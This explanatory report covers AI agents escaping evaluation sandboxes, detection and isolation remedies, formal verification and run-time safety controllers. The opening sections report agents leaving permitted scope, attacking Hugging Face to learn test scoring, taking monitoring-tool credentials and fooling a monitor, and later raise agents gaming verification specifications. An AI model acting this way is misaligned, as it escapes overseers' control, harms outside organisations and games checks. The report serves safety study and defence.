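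At Anthropic, too, the research model searched for other targets when it couldn't reach the one in its exercise, and Opus 4.7 found the real company after having trouble reaching the simulated one. Anthropic has since built a simulated exercise that can only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems.

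An agent may also misjudge what counts as success. METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. They kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Agents can therefore try to leave a sandbox even when the task is possible inside it, if they believe it isn't.

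### Noticing a breach

Anthropic had transcripts of all four incidents but generally checked only a sample of its evaluation runs, and only after they finished. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Of the three organisations in the July disclosure, Anthropic had managed to reach two, and neither had detected the intrusion. PyPI's security systems, however, removed the malicious package after about an hour.

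Hugging Face did much better. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to pick out real threats from its security data, and that this system flagged the attack. Staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face announced the break-in three days before OpenAI's own alert.

OpenAI had programs that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of these programs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, though it is easier to catch an incident one has already studied.

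Detection is also of little use if nobody acts on it. The alert on 27 June worked, and staff correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the evaluation continued. The internal team's observations in May did not lead to a shutdown either. The evidence for both warnings comes mainly from OpenAI, which limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed date from 7 July or later.

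### What isolation costs

Stronger isolation can make a breach harder to notice. Many companies install security software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious behaviour. When corporate security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they found that this software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine that isolated Claude. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

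Putting the security software inside the virtual machine would let it monitor activity there again, but an agent that took over the virtual machine could tamper with the software. This risk is realistic because on 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials belonging to the company's monitoring tool.

Isolation can also make a product less reliable. Claude Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent out of the virtual machine and kept only the code that the agent runs inside it. The agent can now help the user fix a fault, while the virtual machine still restricts the files and network connections available to that code.

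The tightest boundaries reduce an AI system's usefulness the most. In Anthropic's chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. It can do little damage there, but it also can't open the files on a user's computer or keep a workspace from one session to the next.

### The remedies and their gaps

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) set out rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Evaluations should have no internet access by default, and the evaluator should verify this before each one begins. The only outside connection should be to the model itself. Evaluators should tell the model explicitly what is off limits, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim about its surroundings. A monitor should follow each run as it happens, end it if the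 model goes out of bounds, and alert a person.

Anthropic follows the same practices internally, and its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and puts two separate layers of network control around them. It also bars high-risk work from reaching the internet through another service, which brings its setup closer to Lampson's transitivity rule.

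Checking that the sandbox was sealed before each evaluation would probably have prevented the Anthropic incidents, but it would not have revealed the unknown flaw at OpenAI. To find such flaws, Anthropic recommends having the model under test try to escape before the evaluation, under close human supervision. As with Anderson's hired attackers, a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. The evidence is even weaker if the attempt is much shorter than the evaluation, or involves one agent when the evaluation will involve hundreds.

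Anthropic also tells evaluators to confirm that every task is solvable in principle. This is hard for tests at the limit of what models can do, which may have no known solution. OpenAI is instead training its models to recognise a broken or impossible task and stop safely, which would help even when evaluators haven't spotted the problem.

Monitors can make the same mistakes as the models they watch. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A second set, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's mistaken argument that its surroundings were simulated.

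Some evaluations require internet access, so there is no network isolation to verify. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. In the case involving Claude Mythos 5, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access. For tests of this kind, Anthropic says it will work with evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that exceeds its limits.

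Isolation also doesn't protect what people put inside the boundary. A misbehaving agent in Claude Cowork could still damage files in any folder its user had allowed it to change. An agent that maintains a production database needs access to it, so protecting the database depends on controls over what the agent does there.

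## Formal verification: what a proof of safety covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has no flaw of a stated kind, which failed attacks on a sandbox can't show. It starts from a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do, and a model, which describes the system and its surroundings mathematically. The proof shows that the model meets the specification for every input in a stated range.

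A proof gives people a reason to rely on a mechanism that stops actions, such as a permission checker or the kernel underneath a sandbox, but it doesn't stop any action itself.

Testing works least well where failures have to be very rare. Bloomfield and Rushby give the typical target for critical control systems as less than one failure in a billion demands, and argue that testing alone cannot show that a system meets it. To be 95% confident, engineers would need about three billion independent tests without a failure, which would take 95 years at one test per second. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which is hard to ensure when an agent or an attacker chooses the inputs.

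### Bounding a small network

Suppose a small neural network sets the speed of a warehouse robot. The input *x* is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle, and the output *y* is the speed in metres per second. The network has two neurons, which use ReLU, a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

- First neuron: *a* = ReLU(*x*)
- Second neuron: *b* = ReLU(*x* − 1)
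- Output: *y* = *a* − *b*

The specification is that the speed never exceeds 1.5 for any distance from 0 to 2.

A tester could try distances of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. All would pass, but the distances in between would remain untested. Interval arithmetic covers them by bounding the network's output for the whole range at once. If *x* is between 0 and 2, then *a* is between 0 and 2 and *b* is between 0 and 1. The output is therefore between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

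These bounds are correct but loose. They prove that the speed never exceeds 2, but not that it stays within the limit of 1.5, even though the real speed rises only to 1 and stays there. The upper bound of 2 comes from combining *a* = 2 with *b* = 0, which can't happen, because *a* is 2 only when *x* is 2, and then *b* is 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same input.

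One remedy is to split the range and bound each piece separately:

| Distance *x* | *a* | *b* | Bounds on speed *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

*y* is at most 1.5 on every piece, and the pieces cover the whole range, so the property holds. Another remedy is to write the bounds on *a* and *b* in terms of *x*. In this range *a* equals *x*, and *b* is at least *x* − 1, so *y* is at most *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1, which gives the true maximum in one step.

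*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verifiers in this annual contest combine the two remedies. They bound the output with expressions like *x* − 1 and split the problem into pieces when the bounds are too loose. If they need too many pieces, they run out of time. A verifier can therefore return a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the property), or "unknown", which may only mean that its bounds were too loose.

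Even with the proof, the robot could hurt someone. A speed of 1 may be too fast for a heavy robot near a person, the sensor may report two metres when the obstacle is half a metre away, or the program that did the arithmetic may have a bug. A proof establishes safety only if the specification captures the harm, the model matches the real system and its surroundings, and the proof tools and any unverified parts work.

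### Specifications that miss the harm

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the verified part to the network and operating system | 11 |
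| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The protocols by which the servers coordinate | 0 |

One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice, and a server should carry it out only once. Otherwise, a request to add one to a counter could add two. IronFleet's code handled duplicate requests correctly, but its specification didn't require it to. The researchers disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification.

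IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug. They said they knew about the omission and had set out to prove linearizability, which they said did not include carrying out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect this guarantee, and admitted that they themselves had not noticed its absence at first. People who rely on a specification can therefore be misled even when it is exactly what its developers intended.

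The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. In the program, one user uploads a photo and then announces it in a post. The program was supposed to check that anyone who could see the post could also see the photo. Instead, it checked for the post a second time, so the check always passed.

Engineers can look for such gaps by breaking a program on purpose and seeing whether the proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes random changes to the code. The tool needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function, to find changes that disabled IronFleet's protection but still passed verification.

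Specifications are harder to write when the harm depends on meaning. One set of problems in the 2026 competition tests whether chatbots recognise when a user asks if they are human. A program can't check "every way of asking this question", so the designers generated variations of each sentence, converted them into points in a 30-dimensional space, and drew the smallest box around the points. The task is to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. Such a proof covers far more points than testing could, but a phrasing that nobody generated may lie outside the box.

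### The model and the real system

The best-known verified operating-system kernel is seL4. Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code meet its specification. According to the seL4 project, the proofs also rule out whole classes of common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. This matters for sandboxes because a kernel flaw helped OpenAI's agents escape a container in July 2026.

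seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what could still go wrong. The proofs take for granted about 340 lines of low-level code in the version for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. They also assume that the hardware behaves as the model predicts and that no device overwrites the kernel. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty driver for one could break the kernel's protection. Anyone who builds a system with such devices has to verify their drivers too.

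The proof that secrets don't leak is also limited to the channels in the model. These include storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels, so a program could still leak secrets through covert channels like those Lampson described.

The developers see the list of assumptions as a strength, since people who want to trust the kernel can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines of code. The list can also get shorter. The original proof assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, was correct, but an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output on some types of processor. Other assumptions will always remain, because no proof can prevent a cosmic ray from changing a value in memory.

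When an AI system acts in the physical world, a proof of its safety depends much more on the model of the physical system. In one set of competition problems, a neural network has to keep a four-rotor drone stable. The two best tools settled all 80 problems and proved the property in 68 of them. But the drone in these proofs is a second, small neural network, which the designers trained to imitate the equations of a drone moving in two dimensions. Somebody still has to show that a real drone, in wind and with worn rotors, behaves enough like this second network.

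Another set of problems concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Since nobody can write down every image a runway camera might produce, a second network generates the images. It takes two numbers for the aircraft's position and heading, and two more for all other variation in the scene. A proof covers only the images the second network can produce, which may not include a wet taxiway at dusk.

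Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that rounding can determine whether a borderline input breaks a property, so the result may depend on which software runs the network. The competition's organisers fixed one version of the software. An engineer would need to do the same for a deployed system, or leave a margin larger than the rounding error.

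### Errors in tools and unverified code

Most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found came from mistaken assumptions about the network or the operating system. Chapar's verified code assumed a reliable network, but its unverified code sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A single lost message could permanently hide an update from the users of another server. Verdi deleted its old saved copy of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between could lose data.

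One crash occurred in code that Verdi's developers had generated from verified source. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran out of a type of working memory while listing the missed requests. The proof did not cover memory use.

The tool bugs were more alarming because they could make a proof worthless without anyone noticing. IronFleet's build program ran the verifier on each file and searched the output for errors. If the underlying prover crashed, the build program stopped reading before the crash message and reported success for any program, even one containing a false assertion. This could happen on an ordinary installation because IronFleet came with incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. A simple precaution is to check that the tools reject a false statement.

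The study is good evidence for verification. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no errors in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. Four widely used unverified systems had 12 reported protocol bugs in a single year. Those systems are much larger and have far more users, so the totals aren't comparable, but Fonseca and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference, which is that a verified part can fail only if the program has a bug and the specification or the tools have a matching gap, while a single mistake is enough to make an unverified part fail.

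Tools for verifying neural networks are less mature. Of the 13 in the 2026 competition, eight gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One new tool, Agate, gave 955 of these answers, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, gave one such answer, on a set of problems that its developers had designed to catch false proofs.

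A false proof is more dangerous than a false counterexample, which anyone can expose by running the network on the suggested input. The organisers therefore want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Neural networks within reach

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program for verifying neural networks, and tried it on ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu uses 45 networks with 300 neurons each. One of the ten properties they checked was that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

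In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. For each failure, the tools produced a specific situation in which the network gave the wrong output, so engineers know where to look.

In the competition's main track, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The problems varied greatly in both network size and property:

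| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Suitable advice across a range of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | Grid limits hold, within a tolerance, when demand varies | 68 of 69 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Same label when the camera moves or turns very slightly | 99 of 100 |
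| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label when pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 |

The VGG16 classifier has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but the properties proved for it are much narrower. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of possible flight situations, while the VGG16 properties cover slight changes to particular images, in some cases to a single pixel. In the indoor recognition problems, a proof may cover camera movements of only a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof rules out some sudden errors, but only near one known image.

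Engineers can train networks to make proofs easier, but many of the networks' answers still have no guarantee. One such network labelled 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the set, the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN could prove that the label stayed correct under very slight pixel changes. For a network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

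Language models are much harder to verify. The competition's main track includes transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but they classify or generate images rather than text. As *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, the number of possible text inputs grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens. A verifier can't check that many inputs one at a time, so a proof has to exploit some structure, for example by covering every input that fits a grammatical pattern.

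*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows what researchers can currently certify about GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. The method is meant to prove that the model's next token stays the same when the numbers representing a prompt change very slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, it succeeded for 40% of 50 samples. A smaller safety margin raised this to 54%, but checks then found that some certificates were false. Changes this small probably never turn one real prompt into another. A proof that a far larger model will never delete a production database, whatever it reads, would be a different kind of result.

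### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, a group of AI researchers proposed a more ambitious use of proof, called Guaranteed Safe AI. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on how often harm occurs. The British research agency ARIA has funded work in this direction through its Safeguarded AI programme.

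For an agent like the one at PocketOS, the world model would describe what each command does to servers and stored data. The specification might require that no production data disappear without a recoverable copy. The verifier could check each plan before the agent carried it out, so no one would have to prove anything about the language model itself.

Critics think the world model is the weakest part. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules that a program could use to derive the effects of an action. Even with such rules, a proof would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Proving a specification such as "this plan will not injure anyone" would also require a model of how people respond to the plan, and nobody has one that is precise enough.

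A world model can be inexact, however, as long as it allows for everything the world might do. A proof that holds even when any command may fail and any message may arrive twice also holds in a world where these things seldom happen. But a model that allows for more than really happens can leave true properties unproved, as the loose but correct bounds on the robot's speed did. If a model included every possible human reaction, probably almost no plans could be proved safe.

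The proposal is more convincing for narrow systems whose rules people already know. Power grids obey well-studied equations, and the competition's power-grid problems include those equations in the network being verified, although the designers concede that their variations in demand do not exactly match physical laws. Software is an even better case, because people write its rules and can inspect them.

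Supporters also argue that the limited use of formal methods in the past is a poor guide to the future. They expect proof to become worth the effort as adversaries grow more dangerous, and to take less effort as AI gets better at mathematics. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described a system that examined a neural network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program implementing the method the network had learned. The researchers could then prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, and people could run it in place of the network. Tegmark called this a toy example. It was also unusually easy to specify, since everyone agrees on what addition is, and it didn't require a model of the outside world.

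Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one approach among several but thinks many papers on it substantially over-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call the Guaranteed Safe AI proposals speculative, which still seems right for an AI that acts freely in the open world. These objections have much less force against proving that a particular file system never discards its last backup.

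### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics cite Rice's theorem (1953) as evidence that nobody can ever verify the safety of advanced AI. The theorem concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a database. Take any program *P* that cannot touch the database, and write a new program that runs *P* and then deletes the database. The new program deletes the database only if *P* finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any such *P* will finish, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

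The theorem rules out a checker that is always right and always gives an answer. It allows one that sometimes answers "unknown". Safety requires a proof only for the systems people choose to run, so a cautious operator can refuse to run any program that gets that answer. The theorem also doesn't prevent people from proving properties of a particular program, as the seL4 developers did, or from designing a program to make a proof easy.

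The theorem doesn't apply to a single run of a neural network of fixed size, because the computation always finishes. The difficulty there is the amount of computation that verification can take. One set of competition problems consists of logic puzzles translated into networks with one hidden layer, so that verifying a network solves its puzzle. A verification method that was fast on every network would therefore solve every puzzle of this type quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. An agent that writes and runs its own programs comes closer to the situation the theorem describes, but the theorem wouldn't apply if those programs had a time limit.

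### Cheaper proofs

Computer-checked proofs used to take experts years, and AI has sharply reduced that time. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents completed the work in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

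People can trust these proofs without trusting the agents. Checking a proof is much simpler than finding one, and the checker rejects an invalid step no matter who wrote it. The seL4 developers rely on the same principle and say that anyone worried about their proof should worry about its assumptions instead.

If proofs took less work, some of those assumptions could become unnecessary. Other researchers have verified the kind of low-level code that seL4's proofs assume is correct, and seL4's developers say they could in theory eliminate all their specific assumptions about such code. Fonseca and colleagues estimated that verifying the communication code would have prevented about half of the 11 bugs in the unverified linking code. Easier proofs would also make it easier to test specifications by deliberately breaking programs, since each attempt requires another verification.

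AI is also writing verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck over two months using Claude Code, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. This is impressive for a new tool, but the record comes from testing, and the competition did not require a proof that Vibecheck's own code is correct.

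Mathematical proofs avoid the two hardest premises of a safety proof, which are that the specification captures what people want and that the model matches the real world. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The statement is short, mathematicians agree on what it means, and its truth doesn't depend on a sensor or a network connection. "Don't lose customers' data" is much harder to state precisely, and whether a system obeys it depends on what the hosting provider does. A faster prover would not have revealed to IronFleet's users that a guarantee was missing, or shown that a simulated drone flies like a real one.

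Delegating the work to AI may make gaps in specifications more dangerous. An agent whose job is to produce a program that passes verification can succeed by meeting the specification without meeting its purpose. The version of IronFleet without its protection against duplicates would have counted as a success. Fonseca and colleagues noted that the soundness of verification tools matters even more when the programmer is an adversary. Agents that attacked a company to learn how a test was scored might well attack a build program that reports success whenever the prover crashes. It is therefore safer to keep the specification and the checker where the agent can't change them, and to have someone else test both.

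Formal verification is most promising for small components whose purpose people can state exactly, such as a program that checks permissions or a safety controller that is simple enough to verify and can take over from a more complicated AI.

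## Run-time safety controllers

A run-time safety controller is a simple, trusted mechanism that monitors a system's state and takes over when the system nears a safety limit. It lets engineers use a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, because safety depends on the simple mechanism instead. The complex controller can also be a person, such as a fighter pilot.

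Most programmed constraints can only block an action, which doesn't help a car already moving at 20 metres per second. A run-time safety controller can replace the action it blocks with one of its own, such as braking.

### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. *S3A* (2012) sums up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and mentions uses in pacemakers, avionics and a fleet of remote-controlled cars. The design has three parts:

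- a complex controller, which does the job but may contain errors;
- a safety controller, which only has to keep the system safe and is simple enough to verify;
- a decision module, which determines whose command reaches the machine.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a version in which the decision module repeats four steps at short intervals, such as ten times a second:

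1. It takes the command that the complex controller wants to give.
2. It predicts the state that this command would lead to.
3. It simulates the safety controller taking over from that state.
4. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends somewhere the system can safely remain, it passes the command on. Otherwise it uses the safety controller's command.

Every command that passes this check leaves an escape route open. If the next command fails the check, the safety controller can still follow the route that the module found one step earlier. The system therefore stays safe whatever the complex controller does, even if it issues the commands most likely to cause a crash. Engineers can also replace the complex controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. This is useful for AI models because developers update them often.

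*Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes a version that doesn't need the simulation, in which the safety controller comes with a recovery region and the complex controller is free to act inside it. The safety controller doesn't always need a proof in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that the decision module can check the safety controller's proposals while the system runs. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

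The guarantee depends on the trusted parts, the safety controller and the decision module, running correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects a machine only from faults in the complex controller. If the trusted parts share a computer with the complex controller, a crash or malicious software could disable all three. *S3A* therefore moves the trusted parts to a separate chip.

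### When to take over

A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it certainly will. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish states in which nothing has gone wrong from states in which the controller can still prevent harm. Only the second group, called the safe set, is useful for deciding when the controller should take over.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the boundary of the safe set is the stopping distance. At speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a braking rate *a*, the car needs *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a delay of 0.2 seconds, this gives:

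| Road | Braking rate | Travelled during the delay | Travelled while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 m/s² | 4 m | 33.3 m | about 37 m |
| Wet | 3 m/s² | 4 m | 66.7 m | about 71 m |

A controller designed for dry roads starts braking when the obstacle is 37 metres away. On a wet road, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (51 km/h), even though the controller follows its rule exactly and a proof that it does so would still be correct.

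Engineers can allow for uncertainty by assuming the worst braking rate the car might have. The controller would then brake at 71 metres on every road. On a dry road, that is more than 30 metres earlier than necessary, and drivers might well switch it off. Measuring the road's grip would avoid the early braking, but then safety would depend on another sensor.

### Control barrier functions

A controller that switches straight to full braking is uncomfortable for passengers and hard on the machinery. Control barrier functions allow it to intervene gradually. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define the safe set with a function *h*(*x*) of the system's state *x*. The function is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. A common form of the rule is

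d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*k*·*h*(*x*),

where *k* is a positive constant. The margin *h* may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. When *h* reaches zero it can't shrink any further, so a system that starts inside the safe set stays there. If noise pushes the system slightly outside, *h* becomes negative and the rule forces it to rise again.

For the car, leaving out the delay, *h* can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop: *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*, where *d* is the distance to the obstacle. If the car brakes at a rate *u*, then *h* changes at −*v*(1 − *u*/*a*). Putting this into the rule gives the least braking allowed:

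*u* ≥ *a*(1 − *kh*/*v*).

With *k* = 1 per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road would have to brake as follows:

| Distance to obstacle | *h* | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | none |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | 1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | 4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | 6 m/s² (full) |

The controller then chooses the command that satisfies the rule and is closest to the one the driver or the complex controller gave. Computers can do this quickly because the rule is linear in the command.

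Finding a suitable *h* is harder. The distance *d* alone wouldn't work, because its rate of change is −*v* however hard the car is braking. Hobbs and colleagues warn that for complicated systems the calculation may be intractable, or may produce a safe set much smaller than the real one. A controller with too small a safe set intervenes when it doesn't need to.

### Shields for learning systems

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it may try dangerous actions unless a shield prevents it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that can be placed either before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it checks each chosen action and replaces only the unsafe ones.

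Both kinds need a model of the surroundings. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates a tool that generates the model automatically and computes the shield once, before training begins. In one of its test environments, the learner has to cross a slippery cliff without sliding into lava. The user doesn't have to write the model or even look at it, because the cliff is a small computer game whose rules the tool can read. For a hospital robot, somebody would have to work out the rules.

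### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

A run-time safety controller prevents harm if it can measure the relevant state, can predict the system's behaviour accurately enough, has the power and time to recover, and has a safe fallback. The fallback depends on the machine. A car can usually stop, a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, perhaps in a circle, and a spacecraft can move to an orbit that keeps it clear of other spacecraft.

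In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft could only radio the student to recover, and did so three times. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the aircraft's wings level and pulled up, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

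Auto GCAS uses navigation data and a digital terrain map to predict the path of its own escape manoeuvre. It takes over when that path, plus a safety buffer, would touch the ground. The F-16 version always performs the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5g pull-up. Engineers could verify this manoeuvre beforehand, and pilots recognise it from their training.

Avoiding ground collisions is unusually well suited to a run-time safety controller because the terrain doesn't move, engineers know how an F-16 flies, and the sky above the aircraft is usually empty.

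In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin helped develop the system. The count may be somewhat old, since the company's undated web page *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures, and the count omits any crashes the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, a type of accident that accounts for three-quarters of all F-16 deaths.

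The engineers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because the system can't protect pilots who turn it off. One told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so.

In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting, to find out when pilots would consider an intervention by the system unnecessary. Based on the results, the engineers decided that the system should act only in the last 1.5 seconds before a recovery becomes impossible. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system rarely has to overrule one.

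Other requirements keep Auto GCAS from acting during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a system that supplies its data has failed. Pilots can choose a smaller buffer for low flying and can interrupt a manoeuvre already under way.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. It resembled a Simplex safety controller in that it was a simple mechanism that monitored the aircraft's state and could counteract the pilots.

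On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors read about 21 degrees too high because it was miscalibrated. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, relied on that sensor alone and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots countered it more than twenty times before they lost control. The investigators also found that the manuals didn't explain MCAS and that Boeing had wrongly assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction.

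Less than five months later, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. By then pilots knew about the system, and the crew cut power to the motor that MCAS used. But they couldn't move the tail surface by hand, and after the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

The two aviation systems differed in almost every condition that matters:

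| | Auto GCAS | MCAS as first built |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Navigation, aircraft performance and terrain, with checks for faults | One sensor |
| When the data are faulty | Designed not to act | Acted |
| Duration | Ends when the aircraft is clear of the ground | Repeated while the reading stayed high |
| The pilots' power to stop it | Can interrupt it or turn it off | Could interrupt it briefly, or cut power to the motor |
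| What pilots knew | Trained to expect the manoeuvre | Lion Air's crew had no explanation of it |

MCAS followed its rule, as the braking controller did on the wet road. Bloomfield and Rushby list the 737 MAX crashes as failures of the whole system rather than of one component. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors and stays inactive if they disagree, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

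A safety controller can introduce a new danger. Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding one where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the safety controller adds parts that can fail and places to attack.

### AI agents that operate machines

Run-time safety controllers are easiest to apply to AI systems that act in the physical world. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds on Simplex for such systems because completely verifying realistic ones is still infeasible.

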